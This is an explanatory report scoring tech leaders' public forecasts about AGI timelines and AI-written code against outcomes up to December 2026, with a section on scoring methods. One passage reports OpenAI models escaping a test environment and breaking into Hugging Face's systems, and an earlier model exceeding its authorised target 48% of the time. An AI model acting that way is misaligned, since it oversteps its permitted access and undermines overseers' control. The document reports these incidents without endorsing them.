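# The track record of tech leaders' public forecasts about AI and geopolitics

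## What counts as a forecast, and how is one scored?

Founders and chief executives of technology companies often publicly predict what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do and by when. They also predict which country will lead in AI and how new laws or trade restrictions will affect the industry. They make these predictions in interviews, conference talks, blog posts and testimony to legislatures. Many of the predictions include a year, so anyone can compare them with what happened once that year is over.

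Some of these people now formally advise the US government. In March 2026 President Trump named the first 13 members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, including Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin and the venture investor Marc Andreessen (White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*, 2026). All but one of the 13 are leading technology executives, according to Scientific American. In October the White House's AI task force, which has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI, commissioned a report from the council on AI risk, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). Task force officials have also met Google,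 Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The people who give this advice also build and sell the technology. They see unreleased systems and spending plans well before outsiders do, which should make them better forecasters. They also profit when investors, customers and officials expect rapid progress, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Only a record of dated statements and outcomes can show which effect is larger.

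### Tech leaders, forecasts and statements that resemble forecasts

A tech leader is a founder, chief executive, chair or head of research at a technology company, or a former one who still invests in or advises the industry. Examples are Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Academics, journalists and professional forecasters are not included, but their predictions are useful for comparison.

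A forecast is a statement about the future that gives, or clearly implies, an event and a date. Tech leaders say many things that sound like forecasts but don't meet this definition.

A goal is what the speaker is trying to achieve, and it counts as a forecast only if the speaker also said that the company would meet it. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, set a target of one billion AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) by the end of 2025. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) includes this target among the misses, with a note that it was a corporate goal. A missed goal is some evidence about a company's planning, but much weaker evidence about what its chief executive expected.

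Companies have an interest in reclassifying forecasts as goals after the date has passed. When a Tesla owner sued over the company's self-driving promises, its lawyers replied that "mere failure to realize a long-term, aspirational goal is not fraud", as Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reported. They added that the complaint identified no specific timeline. But Musk had said that Tesla would achieve self-driving in 2020, which specifies both an event and a date.

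Sales claims are harder to classify as forecasts. Tesla has told buyers since 2016 that its new cars have "all the needed hardware" to become self-driving, which describes the product and implies a future capability without giving a date. When shareholders sued over what Musk had said about self-driving, the defence called the statements "corporate puffery", promotional talk that no reasonable investor would rely on, and a judge sided with Tesla, according to Electrek. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the shareholders' amended complaint in December 2025, in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc*. The judges found that at least four of the eight disputed statements about timing were "clearly opinions", and that the shareholders had failed to allege that Musk did not honestly believe in the timeline. Honest belief is the right test for fraud, but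 an opinion about when something will happen is still a forecast, and it can be sincere and wrong.

A warning describes a bad outcome so that people will prevent it. If they do, a useful warning may look like an error. A dated warning counts as a forecast when the speaker says the event will happen whatever anyone does. If the speaker says it will happen unless a government adopts some policy, the statement is a conditional forecast, and checking it means estimating what would have happened if the government had chosen differently. A company that says it will leave a country if a law passes is describing its own choice, so the statement is closer to a threat.

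Hedged forecasts are the hardest to score, because no outcome can refute a claim like "AI could replace most programmers by 2027." The problem extends beyond executives. The Predictions Observatory's *Predictions Ranking Methodology* describes how a Mexican university team broke 65 published expert predictions about AI and law for 2025 into 141 claims and checked each one by hand. The experts had given no probabilities, concrete deadlines or verification criteria. Many of the claims were so vague that they were almost impossible to get wrong. The team compares this to the Barnum effect, people's readiness to accept general descriptions as accurate.

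### The scoring steps

Scoring a forecast takes six steps:

1. Find the original words and the date on which the speaker said them. Second-hand versions drop qualifiers, and some quotations circulate under the wrong person's name.
2. Fix the event and the deadline. A bare year runs to 31 December, and a range such as "three to six months" runs to its later end.
3. Choose the measure that will show whether the event happened.
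4. State the outcome up to early December 2026.
5. Give one of five verdicts.
6. If the event came after the deadline, compute the lateness ratio.

Steps 2 to 5 make up the resolution, which uses a rule fixed beforehand to decide whether the event happened. Fixing the rule first matters because forecasters tend to scale back their claims. According to Electrek, Musk first forecast a million robotaxis on the road by the end of the year, then a million people with a test version of Tesla's driver-assistance software, and then access to the test version for every North American customer who had paid for it. Tesla met the last of these. A revised forecast counts as a new entry in the record and doesn't change how the original was resolved.

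The choice of measure can determine whether a forecast is scored as correct. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning (the technique behind modern AI), said that people should stop training radiologists because "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as missed based on employment, since the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3%, from 30,723 to 36,024, between 2014 and 2023. This is a fair test of the advice to stop training them. But Hinton's prediction was about performance, and a scorer who compared software with radiologists at reading particular kinds of scan might get a different result. When both measures are reasonable, it is more honest to report both.

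Each forecast gets one of five verdicts. It came true if the event happened by the deadline, and came true late if the event happened afterwards. It missed if the deadline has passed and the event still has not happened. It can also miss by being too cautious, when the speaker said something would not happen before a certain date and it did. It is still open if the deadline lies ahead. It cannot be scored if it lacks a clear event, a date or a usable measure, as most hedges do.

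Many checkers mark forecasts only "right" or "wrong", so one that came true six months late gets the same mark as one that never came true. The lateness ratio separates them by dividing the time the event took by the time the forecaster allowed, so 1 is on time and 3 is three times as long. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field that ends with predictions for the next twelve months, predicted in its 2018 edition that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The report marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips abroad. The event took about four years and the report had allowed one, so the ratio is about 4.

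The ratio also distorts comparisons between short and long forecasts. Something promised in three months that takes a year scores 4, while a ten-year forecast that comes true three years late scores only 1.3, although it missed by four times as long. If the event has not happened yet, we can calculate only a minimum ratio. Hinton allowed five years and ten have passed, so the ratio is already at least 2 if his forecast is judged by whether radiologists have been replaced.

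### Calibration and the Brier score

Some forecasters attach a probability to each prediction, which allows a finer test. Calibration is how closely their stated confidence matches how often their forecasts come true. If a well-calibrated forecaster calls many events "70% likely," about 70% of them happen.

The usual measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 to evaluate weather forecasts, as Calibration Ledger's *Methodology* explains. The score for a single forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all their forecasts. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25.

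Suppose someone makes ten forecasts at 90% and six of them come true. Each success adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each failure adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 0.06 + 3.24 = 3.30, or 0.33 per forecast, which is worse than saying 50% every time. If the same person had said 60% each time, each success would have added 0.16 and each failure 0.36, for an average of 0.24.

The difference between the two scores is 0.09, the square of the gap between 90% and 60%, and it comes from overconfidence. The other 0.24 comes from not knowing which six would succeed. A forecaster who gave 90% to those six and 10% to the other four would score 0.01. Calibration alone is therefore a modest achievement, since a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by giving the average success rate every time.

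The arithmetic also means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. The log score, which the forecasting platform Metaculus uses, is another. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows how the log score extends to dates and quantities if the forecaster spreads probability over the whole range of possible answers. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* gives the platform's community of forecasters a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions about AI, modestly better than the 0.25 baseline.

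Most tech leaders' statements carry no probability, so they can't be scored this way. "Will" might mean 99% to one speaker and 60% to another, and a scorer who fills in a number is grading their own guess about what the speaker meant. If the scorer treats every flat statement as 100%, each forecast scores 0 or 1, and the average is just the share of misses. Measuring calibration also requires many forecasts at each level of confidence, and most leaders have made only a few dated ones. For most of the record, verdicts and lateness ratios are the best available tools.

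### Three ledgers and the selection problem

Several projects already score predictions about AI, and their results differ widely. Much of the difference comes from how each project chooses which statements to include.

| Ledger | Who runs it | What goes in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report | Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, with collaborators | All of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 | 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses out of 69 |
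| AI Forecast Ledger | Operators who use the handle @forecastledger | The "loudest" public predictions about AI | 1 hit and 4 misses, with 7 still open (August 2026) |
| Keenable | Software from a web-search company, at a user's request | Only predictions whose deadlines passed unmet | 44 statements, all misses |

The State of AI Report has the most complete record of the three, because it grades every forecast it has made and keeps the original wording. Its weakness is that it grades itself. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) says that Benaich has invested in AI companies since 2013, and *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a review of the previous edition, reports that he acknowledges unspecified conflicts of interest. The grading can be generous with partials, the forecasts that got the direction right but failed a specific condition. The strict hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit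 for partials. Before the latest round of grading, two of the project's own pages gave different hit rates for the same 59 forecasts. One page gave 59%, with half credit for partials, and the State of AI Report's scorecard gave 66%, which fits only if each partial counts as a full hit. The five verdicts allow no half credit, so a forecast that fails its stated condition has either missed or come true late.

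Self-grading can also go wrong by accident. World Monitor, a company that publishes AI-generated geopolitical forecasts, released a scorecard of 32 of them in July 2026 and withdrew the figures in October after an audit found scoring errors (Habib, 2026, *We Grade Our Own Forecasts*).

The State of AI report also chooses what to predict. It says it prefers unlikely events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing, because predicting that nothing unusual will happen "would score well and say nothing". When the software engineer Dan Luu graded well-known predictors, the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against bad ones. A hit rate therefore means little without some idea of how hard the questions were.

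The AI Forecast Ledger has clear rules. Each entry shows how its operators grade the claim, with dated evidence. For settled claims, such as Hinton's, two AI models also do a blind check of the verdict. But its focus on the "loudest" forecasts is a problem, because bold claims attract attention, and those with short deadlines fail more often than cautious ones. Only three of the five settled forecasts came from people who ran technology companies (Musk, Altman and Amodei), and all three were wrong. The only correct forecast came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of a non-profit research institute, who bet that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

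Forecasts with short deadlines settle first, which can also skew the score. If leaders who give short deadlines are also the most optimistic, the early score will look worse than the final one. The ledger's seven open entries include Huang's claim that AI will pass every human test by 2029 and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis's expectation that human-level AI is five to ten years away.

Keenable's list includes only misses, so it can't be used to calculate a hit rate, but it can show what misses have in common. Only two of its 44 statements, made by 30 people between 1950 and 2025, were too pessimistic. The number of entries depends on the counting rule, since Musk has six on this list and one on a list that allows one per person. The same tool also produced one version with 23 people and another with 29, although both allowed one prediction per person and had the same cut-off date of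 28 August 2026.

Some of the list's grading is also questionable, as noted in its caveats. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a range of dates with probabilities, but his entry tests only the early end of that range. One of the graded statements, by Altman, contained the word "might". Keenable sells web search to developers of AI applications, and software assembled the list. According to a notice on *Launch watch*, another report from the same tool, the company does not review or verify the contents.

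None of the three is a random sample of what tech leaders have said, and they are not independent of each other. The AI Forecast Ledger and Keenable's lists both include Hinton's forecast about radiologists, Amodei's about AI-written code and Musk's about AI smarter than any human. Keenable also cites Boys Who Cried AI, a catalogue of refuted and still-open predictions that has no category for successes. A reader who consults all three will see the same famous misses several times and may mistake the repetition for extra evidence.

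Choosing people before statements reduces the problem. The AI Prophecy Index (2025) does this for a few writers on AI, with 22 entries each for Carl Shulman and Leopold Aschenbrenner. Luu took futurists from a Wikipedia list instead of choosing the names. But scores still depend on the grader. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had credited the inventor Ray Kurzweil with 86% accuracy on 147 predictions. Luu rechecked the list Diamandis had cited and arrived at 7%.

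The cleanest way to avoid selection bias is to ask everyone the same questions before the answers are known, as the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* did. Tech leaders mostly choose their own questions, wording and dates. Any hit rate for them therefore covers only the statements that someone noticed and wrote down, so individual misses and their causes are more reliable evidence than the percentage.

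## Did human-level AI arrive when leaders said it would?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI that is far better at it than people. Neither term has an agreed definition, and tech leaders have used both loosely. Most of their deadlines have not yet passed. Only one firm forecast in this section's table has reached its deadline, Musk's from April 2024, and it was wrong. But in September 2026 Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both said AGI was here, and whether they are right depends mostly on the definition.

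### The main forecasts

| Date | Speaker and occasion | Forecast, in the speaker's terms | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2011 | Shane Legg, DeepMind co-founder; personal blog | Human-level AGI, most likely in 2025 and on average in 2028 | 2028 | Still open |
| Feb 2017 | Eric Schmidt, Alphabet; security conference | AI as flexible as human thought is still decades away | Not before about 2037 | Depends on the definition |
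| Aug 2023 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic; podcast | In an hour's talk, AI could seem like a well-educated person within two to three years | Aug 2026 | Cannot be scored ("could"), but it happened |
| Mar 2024 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia; Stanford forum | AI does well on any test that people can take | Mar 2029 | Still open |
| Apr 2024 | Elon Musk, Tesla and xAI; interview on X | AI smarter than the smartest human | End of 2025, or Apr 2026 | Missed |
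| June 2024 | Masayoshi Son, SoftBank; shareholder meeting | AI one to ten times smarter than people by 2030 and 10,000 times smarter by 2035 | 2030 and 2035 | Cannot be scored |
| Jan 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI; Bloomberg interview | AGI, with no definition, during Trump's term | Jan 2029 | Still open |
| Jan 2025 | Amodei; World Economic Forum, Davos | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | End of 2027 | Still open |
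| Early 2025 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind; podcast | AI that invents scientific theories, as Einstein did | Early 2030 | Still open |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic; submission to the White House | AI with the intellect of a Nobel Prize winner in most fields | Early 2027 | Still open |
| June 2025 | Musk; startup event | AI "smarter than any human at anything" | End of 2026 | Still open |
| Aug 2026 | Altman; TIME interview | OpenAI will declare internally that it has AGI | Dec 2026 | Still open |

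Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of dated quotations, includes the 2025 statements by Hassabis, Anthropic and Musk. Anthropic's is the most precise in the table. Besides the Nobel-level intellect, it lists the ability to use every digital interface that a human worker uses, reason through a task for hours, days or weeks, and interface with the physical world. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Altman's forecast to Bloomberg, Amodei's at Davos, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who said that superintelligence was "in sight". Zuckerberg's claim cannot be scored because it has no date.

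Son's forecast has dates but no usable measure, because nobody knows how to tell an AI that is 10,000 times smarter than a person from one that is 1,000 times smarter. Legg's is easier to score because he gave probabilities over many years. In 2025 he restated it as a 50% chance of AGI within three years. A 50% forecast earns the same Brier score whether or not the event happens, so it can't help or hurt his record much.

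### The forecasts that have come due

In an April 2024 interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, Musk gave two deadlines for AI smarter than any human. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, quotes him predicting AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", which means around the end of 2025. Reuters, in a story carried by BusinessLIVE (2024), quotes him as saying that if AGI means AI smarter than the smartest human, "it's probably next year, within two years", which extends the deadline to April 2026.

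AI was not smarter than the smartest human on either date. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that in early 2026 the best models scored about 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games without instructions, all of which members of the public can solve. Taylor grades a similar statement that Musk made in 2024 as "mostly false" and adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. The caveat is fair, since the models of late 2025 already beat most people at many written tests. Musk's forecast of the end of 2025 gave AI 21 months from his April 2024 interview, and early December 2026 is 32 months after it. The lateness ratio is therefore at least 1.5 if AGI still hasn't arrived.

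Amodei's August 2023 forecast set a much lower bar. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years a model "could" seem like a generally well-educated human to someone who talked to it for an hour. The models of 2026 pass that test comfortably, but the forecast doesn't count as a hit because Amodei said only that this could happen.

### Claims that AGI has already arrived

Altman came close to claiming AGI several times before anyone at OpenAI seriously claimed it. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" (Fortune (2025)). In a 2026 profile he told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", and a few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". He said reaching AGI would take many medium-sized breakthroughs, according to techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares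 AGI*. By July 2026 he had said on a podcast that "We are now, like, in the singularity", a term for the point at which AI progress becomes too fast for people to follow (Fortune (2026)).

In late August, Huang became the first of the chief executives to claim AGI, saying on an earnings call that it had been achieved for many tasks, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). Three days later, Huang posted "AGI has arrived".

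At Stanford in 2024, Huang said that AI would pass any human test within five years, but that AGI might be much further off if it meant reproducing how human minds work. His 2026 post did not define AGI, and the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus replied that it offered "no evidence and no definitions". Huang also has an obvious financial interest. Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more on the way.

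Brockman conceded that the term AGI is vague, calling it a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" in remarks relayed by the technology writer M.G. Siegler. The term once had legal force because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft made AGI a trigger for changes in their agreement, but Brockman said this was no longer so. He predicted that people looking back in a couple of years will date the creation of AGI to "about this time" (Gizmodo), a forecast that can be checked in 2028.

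The journalist Kevin Roose predicted these announcements in 2025, saying that one or more companies would claim to have achieved AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. Predicting a claim was easier than predicting the technology, because a company could make the claim by its own standard.

The main evidence for the claims was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a player in an unfamiliar game without giving any rules or goals. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, describes 135 such games and a study of 458 people who tried them. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

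The software around a model, called a harness, had already produced one misleading result. In August Nvidia announced a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 using Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model that had scored 30% on its own. Nvidia had added a lasting memory and a second program that stepped in whenever the model got stuck repeating itself. François Chollet, who created the test, objected that Nvidia had solved only the public demonstration games, according to 新智元. That objection doesn't apply to Astra, which was scored on games the public can't see. But OpenAI revised five of its published Astra metrics after the launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

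ARC Prize calls Astra a major milestone but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the test measures only one part of general intelligence and that there may never be a single test for all of it. But the consultancy Forrester says that Astra now meets, if barely, the criteria for a first stage of AGI that Forrester published in August 2025. It accuses critics like Marcus of moving the definition towards superintelligence each time a model gets close. This is a reasonable complaint, but Forrester's first stage requires little more than competent work in one field under close supervision, much less than Amodei or Musk had forecast.

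### One forecast under two definitions

Altman's latest forecast shows how much the definition of AGI matters. In August 2026, TIME published Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, based on long interviews with OpenAI's leaders. According to Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026), Altman estimated in that article that OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by December 2026.

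If AGI means beating people at most tested tasks, the forecast came true about four months early. Astra beat the median person on nearly every level of a test designed to expose the gap between people and AI, and it set new records on several biology, chemistry, medical and physics evaluations, according to Axios. This conclusion depends on using the more generous harness and comparing Astra with the median person. Musk's benchmark was the smartest human, who is much harder to beat.

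AGI could also mean AI that does most paid work unaided. This is close to OpenAI's own definition, a "system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Futurism). The Remote Labor Index measures this directly, using 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields such as software, architecture and video animation. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours, or about 25 hours each (Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*). An AI agent attempts each project from start to finish, and the project counts as automated only if the result is as good as a client would expect from a professional.

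When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, automated 15.8% (Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). "Most" would require more than 50%, so the forecast will have been wrong if no AI system has passed that level by 31 December.

The July figure predates Astra, and the rate had been doubling roughly every three months. At that pace it would pass 50% around the end of 2026, though few benchmarks improve at a constant pace for long. The index also covers only self-contained work that people can do at a computer. Most paid work involves colleagues, customers or physical objects, so even a score above 50% would not settle whether AI had reached human level by OpenAI's definition.

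On a third reading, Altman predicted only that OpenAI would declare that it had reached AGI. The company could make that prediction come true by announcing it, so it would be closer to a statement of plans than a forecast about technology.

### What models can and can't do in December 2026

The best models can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people. They can use ordinary software to do tasks such as laying out a circuit board or filling in a draft tax return. They also prove theorems that mathematicians could not. OpenAI rates Astra as able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step guidance.

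Current models' weaknesses are mostly in long, open-ended work with people. Astra loses what it learns during a game when the session ends, and Forrester says that current models don't adapt to a person's preferences over months or negotiate trade-offs as a colleague would. Most of the freelance projects in the July results still fell short of a professional standard.

How far people can leave models unsupervised is less clear. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI, in a later test based on that incident, Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond its target 48% of the time. But OpenAI acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor. On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that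 AI companies jointly limit how far AI can surpass people, and raise the limit only once they have adequate safeguards (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They evidently expect AI to go well past human level.

### Have the target dates moved?

If a forecaster's view doesn't change, the time remaining should shrink by a year every year. The horizon is receding if the predicted date keeps moving later, so that it stays the same distance away. The next table compares an earlier and a later statement by each speaker, using the latest date when a speaker gave a range.

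| Speaker | Earlier target | Later target | Time between statements | Change in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 2028 (said in 2011) | 2028 (2025) | 14 years | None |
| Musk | End of 2025 (Apr 2024) | End of 2026 (June 2025) | 14 months | 12 months later |
| Amodei | End of 2027 (Jan 2025) | About Jan 2028 (Jan 2026) | 12 months | About a month later |
| Altman | Jan 2029 (Jan 2025) | Dec 2026 (Aug 2026) | 19 months | 25 months earlier |
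| Huang | Mar 2029 (Mar 2024) | Already here (Sept 2026) | 30 months | 30 months earlier |

Only Musk's forecast date has clearly moved later. It was 21 months away in April 2024 and still 18 months away in June 2025. Musk had previously moved the date earlier, from a 2023 forecast of AGI by 2029, as Cheddar noted. The June 2025 forecast, that superintelligence would come "next year for sure", has less than a month left. It will almost certainly miss, because Musk defined superintelligence as AI smarter than any human at anything, so a single task at which some person is better would make the forecast wrong.

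Amodei's date has hardly moved since January 2025. In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* said that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away but might take considerably longer. Amodei had also forecast "two to three years" in 2023, for a model that talks like an educated person, and again in 2025, for the far more demanding standard of systems better than almost all humans at almost all tasks. Repeating that forecast is less damaging than Musk's slipping dates, because the easier event forecast in 2023 did happen.

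In 2025, Hassabis predicted AGI in three to five years, according to Taylor's collection, and in five to ten years, according to the AI Forecast Ledger. At Davos in January 2026, he put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at about 50%. All of these forecasts are compatible with a date around 2030.

Altman and Huang moved their dates earlier, partly because AI improved quickly in 2026 and partly because their definitions became looser. In autumn 2025 Altman called the term AGI "hugely overloaded" and instead set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*). Less than a year later he was again giving a date for AGI, 15 months before the date for the researcher. Most definitions would put AGI after the automated researcher or at about the same time, since a system that can do most intellectual work should be able to do AI research.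 The AGI he predicted must therefore be fairly modest.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Schmidt has underestimated AI at least once. At a conference in February 2017, he admitted that while running Google in the 2000s he had doubted that machine learning would scale up or become flexible, and said "I was proven completely wrong". He then estimated that AGI was still decades away (Hackett (2017), in *Alphabet’s Eric Schmidt*). "Decades" means at least 20 years, so he was forecasting that AGI would not arrive before 2037. If beating people at most tests counts as AGI, Schmidt was too cautious by more than ten years. If AGI has to do most paid work, the forecast is still open, but the progress on freelance projects in 2026 makes it look doubtful. By 2025, Schmidt had changed his view and expected world-class AI programmers within one or two years.

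Other sceptics' forecasts will take longer to judge. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2024 that human-level AI was about a decade away. The AI Forecast Ledger lists this forecast as pending. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said in 2025 that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can was "still decades away or longer". Ng's definition is stricter than Schmidt's, because "any" task includes those hardest for AI.

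ARC Prize was too cautious over a much shorter period. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, it expected that models might solve the games but would need far more moves than people. When it published its human results in April 2026, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI," and presented the data as proof. Astra passed the human baseline less than five months later.

Altman also made a cautious forecast. In 2025 he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if no model could "do things that we ourselves cannot do" by 2030 (Fortune (2025)). Taken literally, the forecast came true in 2026, when AI proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

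## Were the forecasts about AI writing code and doing AI research right?

Forecasts about programming tend to have shorter deadlines than forecasts about AGI, so the deadlines for several have already passed. The best-known forecast is Amodei's, from March 2025, that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. It was wrong about code in general, but it probably came true at Anthropic after the deadline. Forecasts that AI would take over the rest of an engineer's work have been less accurate.

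### What Amodei said

Amodei made the forecast on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Its president, Mike Froman, asked how AI would affect jobs, and Amodei cited programming as one of the areas where AI was improving fastest. He described a world where AI writes 90% of the code and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

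The six-month claim is a forecast, and its deadline was 10 September 2025. The twelve-month claim says only "may", so it cannot be scored.

Amodei also said programmers would still have to specify what the program is for, make the main design decisions, fit the new code to existing code, and judge whether the design was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive until it learned to do this work too. He did not forecast that 90% of programmers would become unnecessary.

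Whether the forecast was right depends on what "the code" means. It could mean all the code in the world or only the code at Anthropic. It could also include only merged code, which a team has accepted into a shared code base, or any code that was useful to someone, such as a script that an engineer runs once and deletes.

### How much code AI was writing at each date

When the deadline passed in September 2025, AI was writing far less than 90% of the code at large companies. That autumn, Google reported that AI was writing 50% of its new code. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, estimated that AI had written "maybe 20%, 30%" of the code in Microsoft's repositories, according to ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development*.

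Amodei nevertheless told Benioff in October 2025 that the forecast was now "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, and Amodei answered "on many teams, you know, not uniformly".

Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, concluded in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that the 90% claim was wrong. It estimated that AI was writing about half of the merged lines across Anthropic, with only a minority of teams near 90%. If all useful code counted, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. Redwood based these estimates on Amodei's public remarks and on private conversations with Anthropic staff.

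Redwood faulted Amodei for not clearly correcting the record after his answer to Benioff, since journalists had reported the first statement. Amodei had an incentive to imply that his forecast was right and that AI was progressing quickly. But Redwood pointed out that people often misquote him, and that anyone who read the whole exchange would get a nearly accurate picture.

In January 2026, engineers at the leading laboratories began to report that AI wrote all of their code. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said that he had not written any code for more than two months and that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Roon also said he no longer wrote code. But an Anthropic spokesperson gave a company-wide figure of 70% to 90%, and about 90% for Claude Code (Nolan 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI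 say AI now writes 100%*). The spokesperson's figure is better evidence, because Cherny is likely to use the tool his team builds more than most.

The figures outside the laboratories were much lower. Nolan also reports a study, published in *Science* that month, which estimated that in the United States AI wrote about 29% of Python functions on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. The share was lower in other countries.

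In March 2026, John Gruber wrote on his technology blog, Daring Fireball, that AI may well have been generating 90% of new lines of code, or more (*Claim Chowder*, 2026). He had marked the forecast in his calendar a year earlier because he expected to laugh at it. He gave no data, but reasoned that people were using AI to create a great deal of software that nobody would otherwise have written, which raises AI's share of new code even if programmers type as much as before.

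The figures published since then are higher, but all are below 90%:

- Google put AI's share of its new code at 75% in April 2026, with engineers approving the results, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).
- Developers surveyed by the software company JetBrains put it at 47%, according to Cross (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*.
- On GitHub, AI agents started more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before merging it.

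These three numbers measure different things. Google's covers one company, and JetBrains' relies on developers' own reports. GitHub's counts proposed changes of any size and leaves out code that people wrote with AI help and submitted under their own names. EconoTimes notes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

The table applies each reading of the forecast at three dates.

| Had AI reached 90%? | September 2025 (deadline) | March 2026 | December 2026 |
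|---|---|---|---|
| All code, merged lines | No; 50% at Google that autumn | No; still at most 75% at Google | Very unlikely; 47% in the JetBrains survey |
| All code, anything useful | Very unlikely | Possibly, in Gruber's view; no data | Possibly; no data |
| Anthropic, merged lines | No; about 50% | Close; 70–90% in January | Probably |
| Anthropic, anything useful | Possibly; nearer 90% than 50% | Probably | Almost certainly |

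The forecast most naturally refers to merged code in general, because Froman had asked about jobs across the economy and Amodei answered about programming as a field. Read that way, the forecast missed. It gave six months and almost 21 have passed, so the lateness ratio is already about 3.5.

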